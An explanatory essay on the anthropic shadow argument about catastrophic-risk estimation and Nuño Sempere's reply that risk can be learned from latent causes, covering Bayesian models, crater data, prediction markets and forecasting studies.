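# Nuño Sempere's argument that anthropic effects do not stop us learning about catastrophic risk

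## How the anthropic shadow is said to distort risk estimates

The anthropic shadow is the alleged tendency of observers to underestimate how often catastrophes occur that could have prevented their existence. Scientists usually estimate the frequency of hazards such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions by counting past cases. But observers can only study histories in which such events did not wipe them out, so according to this argument, a past with few catastrophes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

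*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, sets out the argument that anthropic effects distort risk estimates. The forecaster Nuño Sempere replied in a short post in May 2023. He grants that it is hard to learn about catastrophic risk from a history of survival, but argues that people can still learn about it by observing what would cause or prevent a catastrophe.

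### Selection effects and Bayes's rule

A selection effect occurs when the way you collect data limits what you can infer from it. *Cars in the next lane really do go faster* (Bostrom, 2000) introduces the idea with the example of a net dragged through a pond. If you catch a hundred fish, all more than six inches long, but the mesh is too wide to hold anything smaller, you can't infer from the catch whether the pond also holds smaller fish.

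An observation selection effect is a distortion that occurs because some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them. Bostrom's example is the origin of intelligent life. Intelligent life arose on Earth, but anyone who asks how often it arises on Earth-like planets must come from a planet where it did, however rare that is.

The other tool is Bayes's rule, the standard method for revising a probability when evidence comes in. You multiply the starting probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Then you divide each product by the sum of all the products.

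The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Examples, Tables, and Proof Sketches* gives the example of a drug test in a population where 3% of people use heroin. The test flags 95% of users and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Joe, picked at random from this population, tests positive. Among 1,000 people in the population, 30 are users, of whom about 28 or 29 test positive, and 970 are non-users, of whom 97 test positive. So the probability that Joe uses heroin is only about 23%. The positive result raises the probability a great deal from its starting value of 3%, but that starting value still affects the result.

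### The single-event model

Ćirković and colleagues apply Bayes's rule to the fact that we exist. Ćirković had already published the same model with the same numbers in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

Toba, a volcano in Sumatra, erupted about 74,000 years ago and, according to one speculative hypothesis, cut the human population to about 1,000. Let P be the probability that a given kind of disaster, such as an eruption on that scale, happens during a past period of, say, a million years, and let Q be the probability that humanity survives if it does. The evidence is that we are here now.

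If the eruption never happened, the model treats our existence as certain, so the likelihood is 1. If it did happen, the likelihood is Q. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives (1 − P) × 1 for a past without the eruption and P × Q for a past with it. Bayes's rule then gives:

Probability of a past eruption, given that we exist = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Whenever the eruption is possible but not certain and survival is in doubt, this is smaller than P. Ćirković and colleagues measure the gap with an "overconfidence parameter", which is P divided by the probability just derived. The P in the numerator cancels, leaving:

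Overconfidence = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

In their example, P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, so the eruption has a 50% chance of happening and a 90% chance of killing everyone if it does. The numerator is then 0.55 and the denominator is 0.1, which gives a factor of 5.5.

Among 1,000 hypothetical planets, the eruption strikes 500 and leaves survivors on 50 of them. The other 500 escape it, so 550 planets have observers. Only 50 of those 550, or one in eleven, have had an eruption. The true chance was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high.

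Ćirković and colleagues take this to mean that the actual probability of the event is 5.5 times "our initial estimate". In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that anyone should multiply the frequency of eruptions in the geological record by 5.5.

The factor is larger for deadlier events. With P still at 0.5, a survival chance of 1 in 100 gives 50.5, and a chance of 1 in 1,000 gives 500.5. The factor can be written as P + (1 − P)/Q, so with P fixed below 1, it grows without limit as Q approaches 0. At Q = 0, every survivor sees a past without the event, whether its probability was one in a billion or nine in ten.

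Ćirković and colleagues note that the effect is strongest for rare events, and the rewritten formula also shows why. For a given Q, the factor approaches 1/Q as P shrinks. If the chance of surviving an event is one in ten, the factor can therefore get close to 10 but cannot exceed it.

The 2010 paper then covers N occasions on which a disaster might strike, with the same chances each time. The probability that a planet still has observers after all of them is (1 − P + PQ) raised to the power N. With four occasions and the numbers above, about 9% of planets still have observers at the end. Those planets record about 0.36 disasters on average, whereas the average across all planets would be two if disasters never killed observers.

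### Why the recent past is the most misleading part

The anthropic shadow is said to distort risk estimates because we can't observe past catastrophes that would have prevented our existence. Ćirković's explanation is that a huge catastrophe could happen tomorrow, but if one had happened yesterday, we would not be here to find its traces.

The same reasoning applies less strictly to earlier disasters. Life had time to recover from the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs 65 million years ago. An impact of that size a million years ago would probably have left no time for anything like us to evolve, since recovery from a mass extinction takes tens of millions of years. So the maximum severity compatible with our existence falls as the date approaches the present. Ćirković and colleagues draw this limit as a diagonal line on a chart of severity against time and call the region above it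 the "anthropic shadow".

Ćirković and colleagues distinguish the traces of past catastrophes from the natural sources of future ones. For impacts, the traces are craters and the sources are the asteroids and comets now on Earth-crossing orbits. For supervolcanoes, the traces are old calderas and ash, and the sources are the geological hot spots that feed eruptions. Forecasts require information about the sources, but risk analysts often infer it from the traces. Ćirković and colleagues want analysts who do this to correct for the anthropic shadow, in addition to the usual correction for traces that erosion has destroyed.

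### Certainly fatal events and the cosmic-ray argument

In the extreme case of an event that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues say that we "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They are mainly criticizing a well-known argument about particle accelerators.

Physicists have considered the possibility that the vacuum, the state of empty space, is not in its lowest possible energy state. If it dropped to a lower one, the change would spread outward at about the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued in 1983 that a particle accelerator could not set this off, because such collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, strike the upper atmosphere with energies that Hut, in *Vacuum Stability*, puts at up to about a thousand trillion electronvolts. When two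 cosmic rays collide in space, the energy can be 100,000 times higher. Many of these collisions have happened near enough and long enough ago for their effects to have reached us by now, and none has destroyed us.

Ćirković and colleagues reply that this "should provide us no comfort". Vacuum decay has Q = 0. If it had happened close enough to reach us, we would not be here, so they argue that our survival cannot show that it is rare. They say a 2008 safety study of the Large Hadron Collider made the same mistake by citing the age of the solar system as part of its case.

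Ćirković and colleagues still accept Hut and Rees's point that nature produces far more of the risky collisions than any accelerator will, so accelerators add little to whatever risk already exists. If the natural rate were 10⁻⁵⁰ a year, even a tenfold increase would be trivial. But they deny that Earth's survival shows the natural rate is anything like that low. Their denial depends on treating survival as uninformative when only survivors can ask about the risk, a step that Thomas and other critics dispute.

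### Which hazards the argument covers

Ćirković and colleagues give three conditions for the anthropic shadow to distort a risk estimate. The hazard must have been able to destroy our species or its predecessors, its probability must be sufficiently uncertain, and estimates of its frequency must rest largely on Earth's record. The hazards they name are asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts (both explosions in space), and extremely strong solar flares.

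Most human-made risks are not on the list because they have no long record for the shadow to distort. The paper's examples include nuclear war and artificial intelligence. Accelerator disasters are the exception because cosmic rays provide a natural counterpart.

### The crater record

If the anthropic shadow is real, it might be visible in the record of impact craters. Ćirković and colleagues plotted the size of known craters against their age, using the 2010 Earth Impact Database, and found the region for large, recent craters empty. The one clear outlier was Chicxulub, which formed 65 million years ago. They offer the plot only as a "possible illustration", which is about as strong a claim as it can support.

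Readers on the forum LessWrong tried to reproduce it in a thread titled *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*. One participant's first plots showed a downward slope towards the present, but another pointed out that the logarithmic time scale would create such a slope even if craters formed at random times. There were also data errors, such as the age of one Indian crater. The database used symbols to give it as more than 1,700 and less than 2,100 million years, and removing them turned this into 17,002,100 million.

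The corrected version had a crater in the supposedly empty corner, and medium-sized craters were, if anything, more common in recent times. Crater size did decline somewhat in the period since Chicxulub, but mostly because of the three largest craters. The participant saw "only a faint sign" of the effect.

Even the original gap is weak evidence. The thread's participants counted only two large, old craters, and two events scattered at random over a timeline will both land in its older half one time in four. Another commenter noted that large impacts should have become rarer anyway, because an asteroid that has already hit something cannot hit anything else.

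A better test would compare Earth with places where no observers had to evolve. Some in the thread believed that crater records on the Moon and Mars already show no great mismatch with Earth's, but they could not give a source when asked. Ćirković and colleagues considered the Moon and thought it of limited use. Scientists could not date large numbers of lunar craters precisely, and most of the big ones come from a burst of impacts about 3.8 to 4 billion years ago that reveals little about the usual impact rate.

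### Evidence from outside Earth's record

The third condition contains an important exception, because Ćirković and colleagues accept that knowledge of a hazard largely escapes the bias when it comes from somewhere other than Earth's past. On their account, someone who knew Earth's whole history but no astronomy could not estimate the chance that a passing star or black hole will wreck the planet. Astronomers can estimate it because they know roughly how many such objects there are in our part of the galaxy and how massive they are, and none of that knowledge depends on Earth having been spared.

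Impacts benefit in the same way. A footnote in the 2010 paper concedes that telescope searches for near-Earth objects now matter more for estimating the danger than counting craters does. The paper leaves open a "faint possibility" that a population of large, dark objects has escaped notice and is detectable only through its past impacts. For supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, astronomers can look at other galaxies. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) had gone further, describing the measured rates of all three hazards as free of observer selection effects. That is slightly at odds with the 2010 list, which includes all three.

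How much of the shadow remains in practice therefore varies by hazard. Supervolcanoes look like the hardest of the four, since astronomers can't count them in a survey of the sky, though geologists can still study the hot spots. Sempere's post starts from this kind of evidence about causes.

There seems to be no outside evidence about vacuum decay. For other planet-destroying events, Tegmark and Bostrom could point to the survival of the neighbouring planets and of stars more than 10 billion years old. But vacuum decay would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy another star before it reached them.

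Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date when Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If sterilizing events were frequent, few regions of space would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. Treating Earth as a random draw from the planets that have observers, they calculated that such a late date would be very improbable if sterilizing events happened more often than about once in a billion years, and they ruled out higher rates with 99.9% confidence. An earlier safety report had estimated that nature triggers potentially dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do. Using that estimate, they put the annual risk from accelerators at no more than one in a trillion. This is much the same reassurance that Hut and Rees offered, but it does not rely on the bare fact that Earth is still here.

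## Sempere's argument from evidence about causes

Nuño Sempere writes a newsletter about forecasting. Earlier in 2023 he had explained why he was sceptical about existential risk from artificial intelligence (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). In his May 2023 post, *Updating in the face of anthropic effects is possible*, he makes what he calls a "simple point" in under 500 words, without giving a formal model or mentioning the paper by Ćirković and colleagues. There seems to be no published reply, so objections have to come from work on related questions.

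### The dinosaur astronomer

Sempere asks the reader to imagine being a dinosaur astronomer who watches meteorites arrive. Small ones are harmless, but a big one would kill the astronomer and all its kin. So far n meteorites have arrived, all of them small, and the astronomer must estimate the chance that the next one is big.

The obvious method is to count past cases and apply Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula. If an event has not happened in n cases, the rule gives a 1 in n + 2 chance that it will happen in the next one. After 98 small meteorites, the chance that the next one is large is therefore 1 in 100.

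Sempere objects that every living astronomer has a record like this. If 90% of meteorites were big, very few astronomers would still be alive, but those few would also have seen only small ones. Given that the astronomer is alive, the record has a likelihood of 1 whether big meteorites are common or rare, so by Bayes's rule it can't favour either hypothesis. Sempere says this makes it "difficult" to learn from the record. If Thomas is right that the anthropic shadow creates no bias, even that overstates the problem.

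The astronomer then travels into space to see where the meteorites come from. In one version, the source is a company, Dinosaur Extinction Simulation Society Inc. According to its manual, the next meteorite will be a big one aimed at the astronomer's planet, and a crowd has gathered to watch. In the other, most meteorites come from a cloud of small debris, and observations of other solar systems show that large meteorites almost never occur. The astronomer should raise the estimate in the first case and lower it in the second, regardless of the record of past meteorites.

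Sempere calls such underlying factors latent variables. They make a catastrophe more or less likely, and you can observe them before it happens.

Ćirković and colleagues would accept the debris cloud, because their exception covers evidence from outside Earth's record. Sempere's real-world examples are the competence of institutions, the robustness of preventive measures, the plausibility of each step towards a catastrophe, and how well and honestly people reason when they warn about it. But these are mostly facts about life on Earth, so the 2010 exception does not cover them. They also apply to human-made hazards, which the 2010 paper mostly leaves aside.

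### A numerical example

Sempere gives no numbers, but an invented example illustrates the argument. Suppose that big meteorites make up either 20% or 2% of arrivals, and that the astronomer considers the two rates equally likely. Suppose also that the astronomer learns nothing from surviving, so the two rates remain equally likely after any number of small meteorites. The chance that the next meteorite is big is then the average of the two rates, 11%.

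The astronomer now surveys the debris cloud. The survey is imperfect. If the rate is high, there is a 0.2 probability of finding mostly small debris, and if the rate is low, the probability is 0.8. The astronomer finds mostly small debris. Multiplying each starting probability by its likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the low rate and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the high one. The probability of the low rate is therefore 0.4 out of 0.5, or 80%. The chance that the next meteorite is big becomes:

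(0.8 × 2%) + (0.2 × 20%) = 5.6%

If the astronomer had instead found plenty of large rocks, the probability of the low rate would have fallen to 20% and the chance of a big meteorite would have risen to 16.4%. The two results were equally likely in advance, and 5.6% and 16.4% average to the original 11%, so the astronomer had no reason to expect the survey to be reassuring.

Only living astronomers can carry out the survey, so the likelihoods have to hold among survivors. They do here, because the mixture of rocks still in the cloud does not depend on whether an earlier one hit the planet. For an observation to be evidence, it must be more probable among survivors under one hypothesis than under the other. The record of small meteorites does not meet this condition, because every survivor has such a record.

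The survey result multiplies the odds in favour of the low rate by four, whatever the starting odds. An astronomer who thought survival was itself reassuring would start with better than even odds and multiply those by four. So Sempere's argument does not depend on how the dispute about survival is resolved.

Sempere's astronomer also builds a giant space laser to intercept anything that approaches. The laser reduces the danger but provides no evidence about the cloud. If it stops nine out of ten big meteorites, the chance of being hit by the next arrival falls from 5.6% to 0.56%, but the probability of the low rate stays at 80%. Evidence about whether the laser works is the kind Sempere means by the robustness of preventive measures. The astronomer could gather it by testing the laser on small meteorites, because people would survive a failed test and could record the result.

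### When the cause helped to decide who survived

Institutional competence is a harder case than a debris cloud, because competent institutions may be why some civilizations have survived. If every civilization below a certain standard had died out, all survivors would find that their institutions met it, and they would learn no more from this than from seeing another small meteorite.

In less extreme cases the observer does learn something from the observation, but the estimate of risk can move in an unexpected direction. Suppose that the world is either safe, so that everyone survives, or dangerous. In either kind of world, half of all civilizations have competent institutions, and in a dangerous world these civilizations survive more often. An observer starts with even odds on the two kinds, again granting that survival is no evidence about which is the case, and then finds out whether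 the local institutions are competent. The table gives the observer's estimate of the chance of extinction over the next century, under two assumptions about how many civilizations survive each century in a dangerous world.

| What the observer knows | Competent: 90% survive; incompetent: 10% | Competent: 50% survive; incompetent: 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet about institutions | 9% | 25% |
| Institutions are competent | 6% | 33% |
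| Institutions are incompetent | 15% | 4% |

In the middle column, competent institutions are good news, as common sense suggests. In the right-hand column they are bad news, because incompetent civilizations almost never survive a dangerous world. Of every 51 survivors in such a world, 50 have competent institutions, compared with half of the survivors in a safe one, so finding competence raises the probability that the world is dangerous from 50% to 66%. An observer who finds incompetence can conclude that the world is probably safe, because an incompetent civilization would almost certainly have died out in a dangerous one.

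Sempere's claim holds in both columns, since the observer learns something in each. But he does not discuss how to interpret a latent variable that may have affected who survived, and the obvious interpretation can be wrong.

The reversal happens only because the observer does not know whether the world is dangerous. To someone who already knew it was dangerous, competent institutions would always be good news. Studying the hazard directly therefore helps, for example by working out what a weapon or a pathogen could do. Looking at how institutions handle accidents and ordinary epidemics also helps, because survivors can observe both good and bad performances. But this doesn't remove the problem entirely, since the same competence may have kept those survivors alive.

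### Bets on extinction and on earlier steps

Sempere concludes that we can learn about existential risk from forecasting questions and bets if they concern latent variables and the early steps towards a catastrophe. Questions about the catastrophe itself are hard to learn from. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that nobody can test apocalyptic claims by experiment more than once.

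In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Betting on human extinction fails because the contract would pay out only when nobody was left to collect. Anyone could bet against extinction and win every bet that was ever settled. A 2025 LessWrong post, *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, suggests that this is a large part of why the big prediction markets do not offer such contracts.

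One way around this is to pay the pessimist first. The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that AI could kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky at the start, and Yudkowsky has to pay him back in 2030 if the world is still here. But it is hard to infer anyone's beliefs from the odds. A commenter at Econlib (2017) pointed out that the bet also depends on interest rates and on whether both sides, or their estates, remember to settle it, and another noted that Yudkowsky plainly hopes to lose.

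Another difficulty, besides payment, is that markets correct people's mistakes about extinction in only one direction, according to another forum post, *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*. Someone who overestimates the risk and bets accordingly will gradually lose money, but someone who underestimates it loses nothing until the disaster happens. The post instead proposes markets on near misses, such as large meteors that pass between the Earth and the Moon, accidents with nuclear or biological technology, and conventional wars that involve nuclear powers. These events are survivable and happen repeatedly, so traders who are too optimistic also lose money.

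To learn about extinction risk from near misses, you have to know how many near misses to expect for each hit. For meteors, geometry gives a rough answer. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so if you ignore gravity, about one in 3,600 objects that come closer than the Moon will hit the Earth. Nobody has a comparable ratio for laboratory accidents or conventional wars.

Even a bet on an early step can be mispriced if extinction might come before the payout. The LessWrong post on prediction markets illustrates this with a die. Suppose a contract pays $1 on a roll of 4, 5 or 6, but a roll of 1 cancels the bet, as extinction would. Three of the five remaining rolls win, so a fair price is 60 cents, although the true chance of winning is 50%. In general, the price settles at the probability of the event given that extinction does not happen first. It will therefore be too high for events that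 make extinction less likely and too low for events that make it more likely.

This distortion disappears when a contract settles before any harm can occur. The post gives the example of a market on whether a president will press a button that launches nuclear missiles three weeks later, with a 10% chance of killing everyone. The winners would have their money before the launch, so the price needs no correction. Sempere's advice to bet on early steps is sound when the steps really are that early. The distortion is also small over short periods. In an example with a 3% chance of extinction within the year, the post's author calculates that the price of one contract would rise from 9 to 9.27 cents.

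### Measuring how much a question would teach

Sempere does not explain how forecasters should choose which of the many early steps to ask about. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for this in *Conditional Trees*, using the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 as their test case.

Their measure is the value of information, which is how much you expect the answer to an intermediate question to change your forecast of the final outcome. It depends on both the size of the change and its probability, so a startling event that almost certainly won't occur tends to score low. They express it as the share of the uncertainty about the final outcome that answering the question would remove on average.

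The same method applies to the debris survey. The standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), measured in bits. The astronomer begins with an 11% chance of a big meteorite, which corresponds to 0.500 bits. The two possible survey results would leave 0.311 or 0.644 bits, or 0.478 on average. The survey therefore removes about 4.5% of the uncertainty on average, even though one result would cut the estimated risk roughly in half.

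McCaslin and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They asked what events would change the interviewees' minds and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of these, along with ten of the most popular AI questions on existing forecasting sites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

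Most of the scores were still low. The highest, 6.3%, went to the question of whether AI would cause more than a million unintended deaths, followed by an ineffective response. That is not an early step, since more than a million people would already have died. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%.

The high averages also depend on very few people's answers. The question with the second-highest average, 3.6%, asked whether AI systems would shut many people out of things like voting or their own bank accounts. One respondent, whose score was 25%, gave this event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

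One of the rated questions, which bears on Sempere's example of institutional competence, was whether by 2050 charitable giving would collapse in the United States, corruption would rise sharply there or in Europe, or autocracy would spread dramatically around the world. The superforecasters would on average not have changed their estimates of extinction risk if any of these happened, and a separate group of concerned experts would have lowered theirs slightly. This is weak evidence against the usefulness of institutional competence as a variable, because McCaslin and colleagues picked the question at random from the lower-ranked half of their list, and because general social decline is different from the competence of the bodies that deal with a particular hazard.

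### What forecasters did when the answers came in

The value of information measures how far people expect to change their minds. Two studies of biological risk give some idea of whether they actually change them. Both studies concern early steps of the kind Sempere describes, not extinction itself.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the median expert gave 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and a partner organization found that OpenAI's o3 model already had.

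The experts also put the risk at 1.25% in a world where AI allowed half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, or 0.4% if AI models also had safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened. By their estimates, the robustness of preventive measures matters about as much as the hazard.

The second study compared forecasts with the results of an actual experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from the summer of 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that 77 forecasters predicted the results in advance. The median forecasts were that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the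 group with language models would complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The forecasters treated the trial as modest evidence about the danger. Three months after the first survey, 65 of them answered again, now knowing the result. Of these, 26 had lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 had left it unchanged and nine had raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, they gave a median risk of 0.7%.

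The experts in the earlier study said the risk would be 1.5% once AI matched the virologists on the test. AI had already done so when Active Site's forecasters gave their first estimates, yet their median was still 0.3%. The two studies asked different people and defined the outbreak slightly differently, which may explain part of the gap. People may also be poor judges of how they will react to news, in which case the scores in *Conditional Trees* are less reliable than they look. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking whether forecasters change their views as expected when the first questions resolve in 2030.

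Early questions can also help show whose warnings deserve trust, another of Sempere's latent variables. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters to predict both long-term risks and nearer events. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, so their records gave little reason to prefer one group's long-term estimates to the other's.

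## Whether survival itself is evidence of low risk

In Sempere's example, an astronomer learns nothing from a series of small meteorites, because every living astronomer has seen such a series. Critics of the anthropic shadow think Sempere concedes too much. A long series of small meteorites is improbable if big ones are common, so they think the astronomer can treat it like any other evidence.

Suppose ten meteorites have arrived, all small. If 20% of meteorites are big, the probability of this is 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107. If only 2% are big, it is 0.98¹⁰, or 0.817. Ordinary updating therefore favours the low rate by 7.6 to 1. An astronomer who began with even odds would now give the low rate a probability of 88%, and the chance that the next meteorite is big would fall from 11% to 4.1%. The debris survey favoured the low rate by 4 to 1, so the two together give odds of about 30 to 1, or 97%, and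 the chance of a big meteorite falls to 2.6%. The survey shifts the odds about as much as seven small meteorites do, so it matters most when the record is short.

The two sides disagree about the likelihood of the record. Sempere takes the astronomer's survival as given. His critics also count it as evidence, and survival was less probable at the high rate. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) describes the same choice in a debate about quantum mechanics, where the question is whether the existence of life is evidence or "simply conditioned on from the beginning".

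Ignoring survival as evidence gives odd results in a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. You pick a gun at random, pull the trigger and survive. By Bayes's rule, the probability that you picked the safer gun is now 99.9%, but if survival were not evidence, it would still be 50%.

Now you have to play again, and you can keep your gun or switch to the other. About half of the people who always keep the same gun survive both rounds, compared with only about one in 1,000 of those who always switch, because switching means firing the dangerous gun once. If you had learned nothing from surviving the first round, you would not care which gun you used and would switch for a penny.

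A defender of Sempere's view could treat survival as certain when working out which gun it is and as uncertain when deciding what to do next, but it is hard to see why death would be a real possibility in the second round and not in the first. The example concerns decisions, so it doesn't prove which probability is correct. However, a probability is not much use if it leaves you indifferent between those two guns.

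### Why the bias in the record cancels out

Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors, on average, find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would predict. To see why this may not matter, imagine a planet where catastrophes kill nobody, but each has some chance of turning the sky permanently green. After a million years the sky is still blue. Planets with blue skies have had fewer catastrophes than average, so the inhabitants might think they should raise their estimate of the catastrophe rate.

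The inhabitants would be wrong to change their estimate of the rate because the sky is still blue. The chance that it has stayed blue depends only on how many catastrophes there have been, and they have already counted those. Taking the sky into account would require two adjustments that cancel exactly, because a blue sky suggests that their record understates the rate but is also more probable if the rate is low. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, makes the related point that such selection problems can arise with any set of things, whether or not they are observers.

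The same cancellation occurs when catastrophes are deadly. Suppose that a planet has lasted 11 periods, that each eruption had a 10% chance of leaving survivors, and that the record contains exactly one eruption. The table compares two hypotheses about the chance of an eruption in each period.

| Probability of | If the chance is 1 in 2 | If the chance is 1 in 11 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for 1 in 11 |
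| One eruption, among planets that survive | 38.6% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for 1 in 2 |
| Surviving with one eruption | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for 1 in 11 |
| One eruption, ignoring survival | 0.54% | 38.6% | 72 to 1 for 1 in 11 |

The anthropic shadow appears in the second row, where a single eruption among survivors is evidence for the higher chance. But survival itself is much stronger evidence for the lower one. Together they give odds of 72 to 1, the same odds you get by counting eruptions and ignoring survival.

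The same result holds for any numbers. The probability of having k eruptions and surviving them all is the probability of having k eruptions times Qᵏ, where Q is the chance of surviving each one. Qᵏ does not depend on how probable eruptions are, so it does not affect the comparison.

Thomas uses this reasoning to explain the factor of 5.5. Ćirković and colleagues start with a known chance of one in two and calculate that survivors should expect to find a frequency of one in eleven. A geologist instead knows the frequency and has to infer the chance. According to Thomas, a geologist who finds eruptions in one period out of eleven over a long record should conclude that the chance is about one in eleven.

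Multiplying by 5.5 would mean using the second row of the table without the first. Thomas compares this to base-rate neglect, the mistake of interpreting a test result without considering the starting probability, such as concluding from Joe's positive drug test that he is 95% likely to have used heroin. Thomas also says it is hard to tell exactly what Ćirković and colleagues are claiming, so they may not have meant that anyone should correct the geological record in this way.

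### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

The inhabitants of the planet with the blue sky would have been alive whatever happened to it. The cancellation may fail when the alternative would have left nobody alive to observe it. Thomas tests this with an example called Supervolcano, in which Earth has one inhabitant in each generation and an eruption may occur before each of them is born. Jack, who belongs to a late generation, knows how deadly eruptions are and how many there have been, and he wants to estimate how probable they are.

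People on Mars live through a parallel series of generations but face no risk of extinction. Jill, who lives there at the same time as Jack, studies Earth's history. She could have found that an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, whereas Jack could not have. If the anthropic shadow distorts Jack's estimate, he and Jill should reach different conclusions.

Thomas argues that they should not, because they can share almost all their evidence. Both can know Earth's full history, how the eruptions work, and that Jack and Jill exist. They can't share only his knowledge that he is Jack and hers that she is Jill. Whatever the chance of an eruption, someone with just the shared evidence could be either Jack or Jill, and Thomas considers the two equally likely. So when Jack learns which of the two he is, he learns nothing about eruptions.

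Thomas argues that Jack, like Jill, relies on evidence to know that there was no fatal eruption, even though, unlike her, he doesn't need to look at the record. Jack infers it from the fact that he lives on Earth, late in its history, and he had to learn that fact. For all he could have known beforehand, he might have been Jill.

The argument extends to eruptions that nobody could survive. Jack then finds no eruptions, and Ćirković and colleagues would say that he can have no confidence in an estimate based on that record. Thomas thinks Jack should be confident that the chance is close to zero, just as you would be confident that a coin hardly ever lands heads after 1,000 tails in a row. Zero is probably a slight underestimate, but that is equally true of the coin. On this view, the answer that Laplace's rule gave Sempere's astronomer, 1 in 100 after 98 small meteorites, was reasonable after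 all.

Thomas acknowledges that the comparison with Jill shows only that Jack and Jill should agree, not that Jill can reason about eruptions as she would about coin flips. Eruptions affect how many people ever live, and under some theories of anthropic reasoning this changes the probabilities for everyone, including Martians. Thomas rejects those theories but expects the point to be controversial.

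If Jack's record is good evidence, the comparison to Bostrom's fishing net must be flawed. In that example the wide mesh is no evidence about small fish, but only because the choice of net had nothing to do with the pond. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, its wide mesh would be good evidence that the pond held no small fish, even though the net still couldn't have caught one.

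Thomas makes the same point about survivorship bias. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none has had a fatal heart attack is little evidence about the diet. But it would be impressive if the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100. Jack's presence so late in Earth's history depends on how often eruptions happen, so he resembles the angler with the specially designed net.

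Thomas's paper seems to have no journal version and no formal reply. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, also count a person's existence as data whose probability depends on the hypothesis. But they add a second factor, the probability of being that person out of all existing observers, so their method does not simply restore the ordinary calculation.

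### Two estimates that correct for survival

Thomas also re-examines two attempts to quantify natural risks. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall started from the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual rate of extinction is a constant μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of one in 100 million a year, humanity would almost certainly have survived this long. At about one in 14,000 a year, the probability of surviving this long is roughly one in a million. Our survival therefore favours the lower rate by about a million to one.

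Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that this inference might be biased. If a species takes a long time to develop science, no scientist could discover that their species was young, however high the extinction rate. So they recalculated the likelihoods, taking it as given that humans had survived long enough to study their own past.

In most of their models this made little difference. In one model, where science depends on a single lucky step that takes 20,000 years on average, the likelihood of the higher extinction rate rises from 1 in a million to 2.3 in a million. Even when the step takes billions of years on average, their upper bounds on the extinction rate rise by less than a factor of two. The effect is small because, if extinction usually came quickly, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually early, and their scientists would find that their species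 had a short history.

The exception is a model in which science always takes a fixed time to develop. If that time is close to 200,000 years, every species with scientists has survived at least that long, so its survival is almost no evidence about the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this model implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe, which suggests that human development did not follow a fixed timetable. They conclude that the bias is probably small.

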